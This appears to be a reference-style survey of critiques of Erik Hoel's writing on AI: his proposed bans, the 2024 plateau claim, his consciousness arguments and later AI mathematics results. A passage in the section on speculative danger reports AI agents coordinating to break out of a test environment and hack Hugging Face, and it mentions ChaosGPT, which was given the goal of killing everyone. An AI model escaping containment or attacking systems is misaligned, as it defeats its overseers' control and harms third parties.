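# Criticisms of Erik Hoel's writing on AI, and his replies

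## Who Erik Hoel is and what he has argued about AI

Erik Hoel is an American neuroscientist, novelist and essayist who has written about artificial intelligence since at least 2021, mostly in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He earned his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison under Giulio Tononi, the creator of integrated information theory, which ties a system's consciousness to how strongly its parts act on one another as a single whole. With Tononi and others, he developed the idea of causal emergence, which holds that describing a system in large units, such as groups of neurons, can capture stronger cause-and-effect relations than describing it in its smallest parts. He has also worked at Columbia and Tufts, and has proposed that dreams keep the brain from learning the day's examples too exactly. His novel *The Revelations* (2021) is a murder mystery about young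 consciousness researchers. In early 2026 he presented Bicameral Labs, his nonprofit institute for consciousness research.

His reason for founding Bicameral Labs is also a good part of his reason for writing about AI. He wrote in The Intrinsic Perspective's *My New Org to Solve Consciousness (or Die Trying)* that technology has outrun the science of consciousness, and that the public confusion about AI is one result. The institute plans to work out what a theory of consciousness must look like for evidence to be able to count against it, and so to leave as little room as possible for untestable theories, rather than start from a favored notion of what consciousness is. Hoel had worked on that problem in a 2021 paper with Johannes Kleiner. He had received grants from DARPA (the US military's research agency), the Templeton Foundation and the Army Research Office, but he complained that universities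 reward one-off papers, citation counts and the next grant application, while he wanted "a straight shot all the way through to the end." He also asked readers for introductions to funders in the post, so it is a pitch as well as an explanation.

### The disputed positions

Hoel wants society to ban or restrict AI research. In an essay of June 2021 he called strong AI, a machine with general and human-like intelligence, immoral in itself, whatever good it might do. His model was the Butlerian Jihad in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, a long-ago war against thinking machines, which humanity has outlawed ever since. EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI*, an interview with the economist Russ Roberts, summarized his view of AI as "a species-level threat to humanity." Hoel repeated his demand in *The Intrinsic Perspective* on 15 September 2026, in an essay titled "Humanity's Flight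 93 Moment," after the plane whose passengers fought their hijackers on 11 September 2001. The subtitle identified the target as "smart machines making smarter machines."

In November 2024, Hoel argued in *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, that AI had more or less stopped getting smarter. The essay followed press reports that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Hoel took these reports and other signs to mean "the saturation of AI intelligence at below domain-expert human level." He expected the industry's new method of giving a model more time to work on each answer to help much less than people hoped.

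He also holds that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are not conscious. In late 2025 he presented a proof of this in a preprint called "A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness." The blog post *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* points out that he meant "proof" literally, since the preprint argues a priori and doesn't estimate how likely LLM consciousness is. A year later he was more cautious. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) says that current networks are "unlikely to host consciousness" but does not dismiss artificial consciousness outright. His co-author, Anthony Aguirre, is president of the Future of Life Institute.

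Much of Hoel's recent work concerns how people should build and treat AI while it remains unsettled whether AI is conscious. In *The Intrinsic Perspective* on 24 September 2025, he opposed "exit rights" for chatbots, meaning the power to leave a conversation. By the following autumn he doubted that any single essay or paper would produce agreement. Hoel (2026), in *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI*, proposed avoiding the dispute by building systems that no present or future theory could count as conscious. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) He suggested that engineers could alter existing models until the popular theories of consciousness no longer apply to them. They could also move designs toward systems with almost no potential for consciousness, such as a lookup table, which is a stored list that pairs each input with a ready-made answer, or break up whatever experience a system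 might have. Hoel argued that an AI with good grounds to believe itself non-conscious would then know that its own selfish goals could not matter. He plans to develop these techniques and release them openly.

In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) presented the paper with Aguirre on 2 December and argued that no current AI meets the legal definition of a person. Human beings are natural persons, and he ties that status to a particular kind of consciousness, which he thinks LLMs would lack even if they had some other kind. Companies are "juristic" persons, with rights that the law grants for convenience. Hoel fears that an AI in charge of a company would inherit those rights and use them to press for more, and he points to proposals in Delaware for AI-run companies. He also argues that if AIs could vote, they would soon be able to outnumber human voters by copying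 themselves.

His main texts on AI between June 2021 and November 2026 are these.

| Date | Text | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Essay on the model of *Dune* | Strong AI is immoral in itself; society should ban it |
| 29 March 2024 | "A.I.-Generated Garbage Is Polluting Our Culture" (New York Times) | AI output as cultural pollution |
| November 2024 | *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* | Bigger models no longer bring big gains |
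| August 2025 | "GPT-5's debut is slop" | A poor verdict on OpenAI's new model |
| 24 September 2025 | "Against Treating Chatbots as Conscious" | No "exit rights" for chatbots |
| Late 2025 | "A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness" | Preprint: consciousness requires continual learning |
| February 2026 | *My New Org to Solve Consciousness (or Die Trying)* | Bicameral Labs |
| 29 April 2026 | "We consciousness researchers have failed you" | The field has given no certainty about AI |
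| 23 May 2026 | "But Dumbo could already fly?" | OpenAI's solutions to problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős |
| 5 June 2026 | "Don't dethrone consciousness!" | Belief in conscious LLMs is false and culturally dangerous |
| 15 September 2026 | "Humanity's Flight 93 Moment" | A ban on machines that make smarter machines |
| 12 November 2026 | *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* | AI that engineers design to be non-conscious |
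| November 2026 | *The Rights Monster* | Against legal personhood for AI |

### Capability, consciousness and some other terms

A system's capability is what it can do, and people measure it by performance, such as games won or problems solved. Consciousness is subjective experience, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. A chess program can beat every living human player, and its programmers can count the wins without claiming that it feels tension in a close game or notices that it is playing. A mouse can't play chess, but most people suppose it can feel pain.

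A reader of the 2021 essay commented that Hoel should have separated intelligence and consciousness more clearly, since as far as anyone knew neither required the other. This was a fair request, because the claim that AI progress stalled is about capability, as are most warnings about what AI might do to people. For example, an LLM could break into a bank's computers without being conscious.

About a month later, the blogger who answered the preprint published a follow-up, *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, objecting that Hoel never defines "consciousness" in the preprint. The blogger does credit him with two fixed points, that humans are conscious and that lookup tables are not. But LLMs fall somewhere between the two, where a definition would be needed.

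Most of the remaining terms describe how companies improve LLMs. Pre-training is the first stage, in which an LLM learns to predict text by training on a huge amount of writing. Pre-training scaling means making the model larger and training it on more data. Test-time compute is extra computation used while the model answers, such as reasoning at length or writing several drafts and picking the best. Search means generating many candidate answers and selecting among them, as a chess program does with moves.

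Hoel uses "search" more broadly than that, to cover all test-time compute and also test-time training, in which a model adjusts its own parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to suit the problem at hand. He describes this as a search through possible settings. The choice of word matters because Hoel does not count what search adds as a gain in a model's baseline intelligence. The plateau essay's second title is "Search isn't the same thing as intelligence." Anyone who judges progress by capability will count it, so two people can accept the same test score and still disagree about whether AI has progressed.

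Continual learning, which the consciousness preprint makes a requirement, is lasting change in a system from its experience while it is in use. People learn this way all day, but an LLM's parameters ordinarily stay fixed after training, however many conversations it has. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Recursive self-improvement, the target of the September 2026 essay, is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems.

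### Who the critics are

Some of Hoel's critics think he is too alarmed. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster and with few restrictions, which is nearly the opposite of a ban. Other people dismiss the fear because they think superintelligence is not coming. Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to create it. He was responding to Anthropic employees who had said that AI could kill billions of people, not to Hoel, but his argument would also apply to Hoel's warnings.

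Others share Hoel's alarm about AI but reject his reasons for it. This is common among rationalist writers, the community around the forum LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten, many of whom take AI risk very seriously. They see a claim that progress has stalled as harmful as well as mistaken, because it may persuade governments to relax. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had botched the release of GPT-5 so badly that Washington might get "a very false impression of a lack of AI progress." He was not writing about Hoel, though Hoel had called the same release "slop."

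AI researchers can dispute Hoel's account of how the systems work without disputing his fears. Science-fiction writers have a narrower interest, because he took his picture of a ban from a novel.

His own readers are the most mixed group. One commenter on the 2021 essay proposed pausing AI for a few centuries, since its benefits would still be there afterward. Another thought a ban impossible but welcomed regulation, and guessed that AI would not surpass humans in general until the 2080s. A commenter on the plateau essay in The Intrinsic Perspective called AI a "mirage" and hoped that technology companies would chase it just long enough to build a lot of nuclear power stations. In *Here Comes the Anti-AI Butlerian Jihad!*, McDonald responded to the New York Times essay by recalling a college statistics class where students calculated sums of squares on a roomful of deafening mechanical calculators.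 He asked whether people who had to avoid AI tools would go back to using such machines.

### A threat that had stalled

Critics from any of these camps can point to an apparent tension between Hoel's warning that AI threatens the human species and his claim that it stopped getting much smarter. EconTalk introduced his interview by describing AI systems as "fast becoming as intelligent as humans," but in the plateau essay he said they were stuck below the level of a human expert. If they were stuck, it is hard to see why a ban would be urgent.

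Near the end of his plateau essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel asked whether the turn to search removed concerns about AI safety, and answered that it did not: "Forevermore, we will live with the existential risk of AI." He thought only the timeline had changed, and only if there was no fundamental breakthrough. He added that he hoped he was right, both for human culture and for children who would want their own abilities to matter.

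In early 2026, Hoel wrote in The Intrinsic Perspective that modern AIs do not seem to develop evil hidden goals over time. Borrowing a phrase from a paper by Anthropic and academic co-authors, he said that they fail by being "hot messes." But about seven months later, he was calling for a ban on machines that make smarter machines. In November, when he introduced his plan for non-conscious AI, he wrote that AI capabilities "keep increasing," though unevenly.

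## Is a ban on AI research workable?

What Hoel wants society to stop has changed since 2021, and an objection that sinks one version of his ban can miss another.

Hoel's June 2021 essay, "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI," had a subtitle that proposed banning AI research "by treating it like human-animal hybrids." The rule he suggested for companies was milder than a ban on the whole field. Jetse de Vries (2021), a science-fiction writer, quoted it the next month in his reply, *A Proposal to ban AI research as “A Sound of Thunder”*. A company that wanted to make an AI would have to show that the system couldn't do certain things or pass certain general tests, that it was specialized in some basic way, and that it was "absolutely not conscious in the way humans are." A chess program would pass easily, and so presumably would software that only drives cars. Hoel thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's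 language model at the time, was not yet strong AI but might be getting close.

In 2023 Hoel told his newsletter's readers that the world needed "some sort of cap on the amount of scaling" of artificial neural networks. A brain is limited by the size of the skull and the energy it gets from food, while a network can grow for as long as somebody pays for the computers. Humanity's best chance, he wrote, was "simply to not build extremely large digital brains." The introduction to his EconTalk interview that year added two complaints, that nobody can fully understand the rules by which these systems work and that they belong only to for-profit companies.

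By September 2026 Hoel had a third target, "smart machines making smarter machines," which concerns how companies build an AI rather than its size or inner life.

| Date | What Hoel wanted stopped | What an inspector would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | AI that is general, or conscious as humans are | Whether a system could pass general tests, and whether it has experiences |
| 2023 | Neural networks above a certain size | How big the network is and how much computation went into it |
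| September 2026 | Smart machines that make smarter machines | How much of the work on a new model an AI did |

### Why he appealed to revulsion

The argument of 2021 runs roughly like this:

1. Adding up good and bad outcomes can't settle the matter. Hoel granted that there was as much of a case for a utopia of "great hospitals, autonomous farming, endless leisure time" as for robots hunting people to death.
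2. The road to strong AI is cruel, because researchers would produce many failed minds ("monsters") on the way to a working one.
3. Strong AI would be wrong even if the road were clean. Its owners would have little use for it except as a slave.
4. Such a mind would be an abomination, since people would have manufactured it and it would not have evolved.
5. Science has no accepted theory of consciousness, and the best systems may already be close to the line.
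6. Society forbids human-animal hybrids because it finds them abhorrent, and it should treat strong AI the same way.

A warning about AI's risks is a forecast, and people who hope for benefits such as new hospitals may decide to accept the risk. Calling AI an abomination is a moral objection, which still applies if the hospitals get built. One reader of Hoel's essay, who had expected the usual utilitarian case, thought society might actually support a moral stance. But the reader also noted that the people in *Dune*, Hoel's model for a ban, adopted their rule only after a long war against the machines, and suspected that real people would also wait until the danger appeared.

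Revulsion can support a ban only if enough people feel it, and Hoel's readers were split. One agreed that AI meant a final departure into "an abominable world," whether or not it obeyed us. Another asked what was immoral about owning a machine and attributed the objection to "crypto-christianity." A third pointed out that people had used the same kind of argument to ban research on embryonic stem cells, and doubted that making synthetic beings would cause more harm than evolution had already done to trillions of our ancestors.

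The second and third premises also depend on machines being conscious. If a machine feels nothing, its owner doesn't wrong it by making it work, and a failed version of it is just a program that didn't run well. The fourth premise doesn't depend on consciousness, but people who don't already share the feeling have less reason to accept it than any of the others.

### What makes the hybrid taboo hold

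British law is a useful test of the analogy. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, as amended in 2008, lets licensed scientists create embryos that mix human and animal material. They may not keep such an embryo for more than 14 days or place it in a woman or an animal. The law therefore permits a good deal of research and prohibits physical acts that are easy to identify, which is closer to Hoel's rule for companies than to the ban in his subtitle.

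The limit on creating hybrids holds for other reasons as well. Few laboratories have the skills to attempt one, and most of those need licenses, ethics committee approval and public money. Hardly anyone wants to buy a hybrid. Researchers mostly share the public's disgust, so they do much of the policing themselves.

Little of this carries over to AI. There is no equivalent of a pregnancy to look for, and the demand is enormous. A reader commented in November 2021 that nobody would reach strong AI by building "quasi-human conscious Frankensteins in a lab." The reader expected AI to take over human abilities one at a time, wherever that was profitable, and to do great damage to communities long before strong AI appeared. Another reader thought that work on self-driving cars and GPT-3 would improve the building blocks of strong AI until creating it became too easy and too profitable to prevent.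 Permitted research on hybrids creates no such financial incentive to go further.

One condition for a workable ban, that regulators have only a few conspicuous companies to oversee, is partly met. A commenter in 2023 counted about ten companies with the money and expertise to build the largest networks, and observed that rich countries had already managed to regulate nuclear power and psychedelics "into oblivion." The small number of companies would help regulators enforce a cap on network size more than a ban on a particular kind of mind.

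### Recognizing the forbidden thing

De Vries agreed with Hoel that people shouldn't create abominations, but objected that nobody would know when they had. The abilities a regulator forbids may be closely linked to those the company is trying to develop, and the only way to learn whether a system can pass a forbidden test is to build it and give it the test. He asked what should then be done with a system that passed: "Euthanise it? Keep it nevertheless?" One of Hoel's commenters similarly wondered whether it might already be too late to call something an abomination once it was conscious and had a life story.

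This objection is strong against the part of the rule about consciousness, because nobody agrees on what to measure, but weaker against the general tests. A regulator could test a series of smaller systems and stop the company when the scores began to rise, before the final product was finished. De Vries concluded that only a ban on all AI research would be certain to work, and that such a ban had practically no chance. But few laws are certain to work, and Hoel could accept one that usually works.

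De Vries also cited the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, who had proposed in 2017 that engineers enable AIs to report on their own internal states, so that people could demand reasons for the AIs' decisions. De Vries considered this ability one of the main functions of consciousness. If he was right, making AIs accountable would require making them conscious, which Hoel wanted to forbid. But this does not follow, because a system might report its internal states without feeling anything, as a car does when it signals that its oil is low.

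Hoel did not reply on de Vries's page, and no reply elsewhere is known. His plan for non-conscious AI, which came five years later, is the closest thing to an answer, because a company could then point to how it had built a system instead of waiting for a verdict on the finished system. He did not present the plan as an answer to de Vries.

The problem of defining which AI to ban has come up again since the 2021 proposal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) criticizes a Senate bill, not Hoel, but it makes a familiar complaint, that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This counts against a bill only if today's AI should stay legal.

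### Rivals who carry on

De Vries wrote that some countries would refuse to sign any treaty, and he named North Korea, Iran and Russia's government among those likely to benefit. He preferred to let "the more enlightened civilisations" go first. A commenter on Hoel's 2023 proposal asked whether China would respect a cap on scaling, and whether a small group working from a basement in Toronto would.

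Basements are the easy case for a ban, because they can't hold the chips or supply the electricity needed to train a very large network. China is much harder, as it has the companies, the engineers and a reason to distrust American inspectors. By 2026 the United States was an obstacle too. A week after Hoel's Flight 93 essay, Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, and added, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Merchant (2026) quoted the speech at length in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*. De Vries had imagined responsible countries keeping a promise that rogue ones broke, but Trump, whose country had the leading labs, was declining to make the promise.

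One reader of the 2021 essay, who had grown up during the Cold War, was similarly pessimistic, arguing that emotional talk about nuclear weapons had accomplished very little. Missiles were still aimed at cities, even though nuclear weapons are useful only as a threat. AI has many uses, so it should be harder to give up.

Still, the objection shows only that a ban in one country would be insufficient, not that racing is wise. A country that builds an AI it can't control hasn't won anything, so whether to race depends on how dangerous the AI would be, a question the objection was meant to avoid. Hoel has no known reply to de Vries or the commenter on this point.

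### The cost of stopping

De Vries's main example of a lost benefit is self-driving cars. He took an estimate of 1.35 million traffic deaths in 2016, supposed that such cars would prevent a tenth of them, and got 135,000 lives saved a year. This doesn't clearly count against Hoel, because a car that can only drive is specialized, and the rule de Vries had quoted a page earlier would allow it. The example does count against the subtitle, which calls for a ban on "AI research," and it would also count against Hoel if the commenter was right that driving software helps to build everything else.

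His other example does concern strong AI. If nobody creates conscious machines, then billions of healthy future AIs will never exist to clean the oceans of plastic or crew a ship to another star, and de Vries thought that the "monsters and misfits" of the first generation might be a price worth paying. He compared this to having children, which humanity goes on doing although some pregnancies end in miscarriage or terminal illness. The comparison assumes that we owe existence to beings who don't exist yet. Many people will reject that, and a person who accepts it has to count any miserable AIs among the billions too. (De Vries had a novel on the way about a replicant that passes for human, so he came to the subject with some affection for the characters.)

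He wanted ethics institutes to guide strong AI instead of a ban, and listed several that already existed, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024.

On the other side, one reader of Hoel's essay doubted that AI's benefits would feel like benefits. The reader imagined a grandfather who can no longer drive and whose grandchildren take him wherever and whenever he likes, but who would still be happier driving himself.

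The investor Geoff Ralston has since made the best case that a ban need not sacrifice much. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) accepted that advanced AI would save lives but thought that specialized models could do so, such as those in self-driving cars or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also wanted companies to spread the technology they already have, since its benefits are only starting to arrive. His argument leaves out the benefits that only a general system could provide, and nobody knows how large those are. The argument is Ralston's, not Hoel's, though it fits the exception for specialized systems that Hoel made in 2021. Hoel is not known to have replied directly to de Vries's figures.

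### A speculative danger?

In 2023 Hoel accused people who denied the risk from AI of thinking religiously, and some of his readers accused him of the same thing. He had mentioned ChaosGPT, a program that somebody made by giving OpenAI's GPT the goal of killing everyone on Earth. A self-described "AI risk skeptic" looked up what the program did next and found that it decided to research the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful nuclear weapon ever exploded, by using "the 'google' command." The skeptic wrote that going from this to human extinction was the true religious impulse.

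A reader "firmly on the side of the accelerators" objected that, for AI to become a threat, it would have to develop wants, keep growing, and then compete with humanity instead of cooperating. Another supported limits such as registering large training runs, but complained that a warning without a plausible scenario sounds like religious apologetics. A defender of Hoel answered that a stronger mind would beat us by a checkmate we never saw coming. A beginner can predict losing to a grandmaster without predicting the moves, but that prediction rests on the results of thousands of such games, and we have no similar record of humans facing a stronger mind.

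Since ChaosGPT, AI agents have escaped their limits and attacked a real target. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, described how OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages as they worked together to break out of a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A world takeover by such agents is still a forecast. In December, Higgins (2026) called such fears unfounded in *Hyster-AI*, but he allowed that AI improving itself is concerning "on the face of it." He did not refer to Hoel.

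Hoel is not known to have replied directly to these 2023 comments. His sense of urgency has varied, and in November 2024 he thought the timeline had lengthened. His 2021 argument that AI is an abomination offers a partial answer, because it doesn't rely on an estimate of how likely AI is to cause harm. He needed such an estimate once he began calling AI a threat to the species.

### Smart machines making smarter machines

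Hoel published his September 2026 essay during a panic over AI. An Anthropic researcher had just quit over fears of out-of-control AI, and the leaders of frontier labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were calling for a slowdown (Galloway 2026, *Oppenheimer, Inc*). Opponents suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies turn the rules to their own advantage. The Hidden Forces podcast episode *Will AI Really Kill Us All?* raised that danger in September. In December, Axios ("AI leaders beg") reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had used the phrase "regulatory capture" about the more detailed plan Amodei published in November.

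By 2026, many more people shared Hoel's concerns than in 2021. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic to warn that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traced this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than us at all such activities could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Brakel (2026), the policy director at Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, called for immediate limits in *We must pressure AI companies*, a response to a joint statement by heads of state. In November, the institute singled out Anthropic in *Leading figures condemn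 Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

The new target is narrower than the old one. The ban would allow the chatbots people already use, and even a smarter model would be legal if people did the work of developing it. Inspectors could also ignore the question of whether a model is conscious. But the ban would require major changes to how the labs operate today.

If a lab tells an AI agent to write the code that trains its next model, and that model turns out smarter, Hoel's phrase, read literally, covers this, because a smart machine has helped to make a smarter one. It would also cover a lot of ordinary office work. Salvaggio noted that, according to Anthropic, Claude had written 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared software as of May 2026. Not all of that is training code, but a literal ban would require many engineers to write code themselves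 again.

A softer ban might let the agent write code if a person approved it, and forbid only an AI that picks the experiments, runs them and launches the next training run by itself. The lab in the example would comply as long as an engineer reviewed the agent's work. But the engineer can end up just clicking a button to approve the code, and the finished code won't show whether anybody read it.

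Regulators could try to measure the effect instead. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, did so for Anthropic. According to Salvaggio's summary, the company's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. AI help on code accounted for about 80% of the speedup, though METR stressed its uncertainty. On a simple reading, the company would have made 1.2 years' progress without that help and made two with it, so AI raised the pace by about two-thirds. A law could limit that figure. However, Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. An inspector would need that evidence and would have to be inside the lab to get it.

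This makes the 2026 ban easier to check than a ban on conscious machines, but harder than a cap on size, which an inspector can check by counting chips and monitoring electricity use. However, a size cap wouldn't stop a lab from improving a model without making it bigger. Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) proposed a milder approach, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. An inspector could at least check the date, though somebody must still decide what counts as help.

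The title and subtitle of the September essay don't present its demand as a correction of the 2021 one. Two months later, Hoel was looking for "*good* futures where AI progress continues," and his non-conscious designs would make humans the only beings in that future whose welfare counts. If engineers can build such systems without creating slaves or monsters along the way, most of the moral case of 2021 no longer applies. A ban on machines that make smarter machines would then have to rest almost entirely on the danger they pose.

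## Was it premature to say that AI progress had plateaued?

A ban that rests on the danger of ever-smarter machines makes little sense if the machines have stopped getting smarter, and in November 2024 Hoel argued that they nearly had. His plateau essay in The Intrinsic Perspective comes down to four claims:

1. No model had clearly surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023.
2. The gains since then had come mostly from search, in his broad sense of the word.
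3. Search can't take a system far beyond the model it starts from.
4. Superhuman AI was therefore further away than people thought.

### What he had to go on in 2024

Hoel based his claim of a stall mainly on press reports about Orion. He cited the complaint that it improved too little on GPT-4, and quoted The Information, which had heard from an OpenAI employee that Orion was better at language but perhaps no better at coding. He gave particular weight to Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and strong believer in scaling, who had told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. He also showed scores on MMLU, a test covering subjects from math to law, and saw no significant progress in them since early 2023.

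The Orion reports proved accurate. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would release Orion as GPT-4.5, and Hoel had put the best existing models at a "GPT-4.5ish" level. The MMLU scores are much weaker evidence. Hoel himself quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had called such questions good tests of memorization and not of intelligence. If Patel was right, we can learn little from a flat score about whether the models were getting smarter.

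Hoel offered two explanations for the stall, that neural networks never quite learned to reason and that companies had run out of good text to train them on. A commenter on The Intrinsic Perspective asked which he meant. Hoel apparently replied that he didn't know, and that "there's no great theory on exactly where their limits are." This uncertainty is a serious weakness in a forecast of a plateau.

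Hoel was more confident that the recent gains had come first from better prompts, such as asking a model to reason step by step, and then from companies adding search. His example was AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical Olympiad problems, which he said "just considers a huge number of possibilities." To Hoel this looked like a return to the AI of the 1970s, 80s and 90s. James Lighthill, a British mathematician, had warned in 1973 that search would run into combinatorial explosions, in which the possibilities multiply too fast for a computer to examine them all.

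Hoel then asked whether one Einstein or 1,000 physics undergraduates would be more likely to make a breakthrough in physics. He chose Einstein, unless one of the undergraduates happened to be a future Einstein. He thought the new methods amounted to making many copies of an undergraduate.

Hoel had two smaller complaints, that the new methods helped only in certain subjects and that they cost too much. A chart from OpenAI showed that each equal gain in a math score required multiplying the computation. Hoel quoted the journalist Garrison Lovely, who imagined a system that beat human experts but cost $1 billion for a day's worth of tasks, and who concluded that it couldn't set off an explosion of capabilities. In January 2025 Lovely wrote that his own similar view had been wrong. Hoel lost one source of support, but this doesn't refute him, because he thought search had a bigger problem than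 its price.

The essay is more hedged than its title. Hoel made an exception for fundamental breakthroughs, expected improvements to continue, and called the news only "an early indication." He closed by hoping that he was right and added, "I can't offer much more than that."

### What his readers objected to

One commenter thought that two years of evidence was too little and that nobody should declare a plateau in less than a decade. The complaint about haste was fair. GPT-4 was about twenty months old when Hoel wrote, and OpenAI had taken nearly three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the next big jump wasn't late. But a decade is a long time to wait, since a forecast is useless by then. The commenter allowed that growth might already be slowing, but pointed out that ten years of slower growth could still change AI radically. Hoel has no known reply.

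Hoel apparently did reply to a commenter who denied that search was a "return" to anything. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, combined search with learning in 2016. "The Bitter Lesson," a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that became a manifesto for scaling, named search and learning as the methods that improve with more computing power. "It's all going according to plan," the commenter wrote. On this view, GPT models had left search out by historical accident, and the companies were now putting it back.

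Hoel replied that it was "a stretch" to call the new scaling laws the same as the old one. He argued that if search alone could produce progress, there wouldn't have been an AI winter (a period when funding and interest collapsed). The commenter answered that researchers at the time had no powerful computers. Both have a point about the history, but Hoel addressed "search alone," while the commenter had talked about search combined with learning. The companies weren't relying on search alone, and leaving out learning turned out to matter a good deal.

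Another reader disputed the thought experiment, arguing that Einstein got stuck on quantum mechanics and rejected ideas that thousands of ordinary scientists went on to confirm by careful experiment. This is a little unfair to Einstein, but a crowd can do very well when experiments show which of its ideas are right.

### How far search can go

Simple arithmetic shows when search helps. As an illustration, suppose that a model solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that a checker recognizes a correct answer whenever one turns up. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The same formula works for other success rates:

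| Success rate of one attempt | Chance of success in 100 attempts | Chance of success in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 63% | about 99% |
| 0.01% | about 1% | about 5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hoel is right about the bottom row, where no amount of search helps. But a model in the top row would almost certainly solve the problem in 500 attempts, even though it would look hopeless to anyone who tried it once or twice. A system with search can therefore be far more capable than the same model answering once.

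The illustration makes search look more effective than it is in two ways. First, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not really independent, and the hundredth may add almost nothing. Second, many problems have no reliable checker. In the reply about scaling laws, 10,000 undergraduates voted on proposals for a theory of everything. If one of them has the right theory and the other 9,999 don't recognize it, that theory loses the vote. A computer proof checker would accept a correct proof whoever wrote it, so the comparison fits literature or philosophy better than mathematics.

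Hoel also treated the starting model as fixed, but companies can train it on its own successes. In rough outline, the model makes many attempts at many problems, and a checker marks the ones that worked. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the kind of reasoning used in those successful attempts more likely. When the improved model tries again, it occasionally solves some problems that it could rarely solve before, and those solutions can be used for more training.

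Suppose that training raises the success rate on our problem from 1% to 10%. The number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of success falls from 230 to 22. More importantly, the model has become better at answering *without* search, which is what Hoel meant by baseline intelligence. The company does this training before release, so it isn't continual learning. The model still can't learn directly from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier versions may enable it to solve the harder one.

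Hoel discussed only AlphaProof's search, but the description he quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective also includes this step. During the contest, the system's training loop was "reinforcing proofs of self-generated variations of the contest problems."

### What AI has done since

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The evaluation group METR compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, which was not aimed at Hoel, said that GPT-5 "perfectly fits the exponential trajectory we’ve seen to date." This is evidence against Hoel's forecast that search would not sustain anything like the earlier rate of improvement, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from longer thinking. METR had also found that code written by AI agents often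 worked but needed cleaning up before it could be used, so gains in task length need not bring equally large savings at work.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the announcement "shook the mathematical world." The conjecture concerns how to arrange points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought he knew essentially the best arrangement, but the model found a better one.

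Given this result, Hoel could keep either his claim that search is stuck near its starting point or his claim that the starting point, a model's baseline intelligence, had plateaued, but not both. If the new model was much smarter than GPT-4, baseline intelligence had not plateaued. If it was about as smart and only searched more, search can take a model of that level past what expert mathematicians had managed in 80 years.

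The Navier–Stokes problem is a closer test of Einstein against the undergraduates. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up," with some tiny part of it moving infinitely fast. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had proved in 88 hours that it can. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

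Ten thousand copies of a model, working at once and sending each other millions of messages, are about as close as anyone could come to Hoel's crowd of undergraduates. The agents succeeded, but they built on a strategy from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up. The force driving the combined fluid was too rough to satisfy the rules of the prize, and the agents found a way to keep it smooth. So Hoel was right that search depends on where it starts, but the agents started from everything mathematicians had published, which is a much better starting point than a GPT-4.5ish model on its own.

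The price was also far below $1 billion a day. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computation at several million dollars. The software developer Simon Willison didn't know what the internal model cost to run, but he calculated that the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) the agents wrote across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. The agents wrote about 130 billion of those tokens for Navier–Stokes in less than four days, which would cost $6.5 million at those prices.

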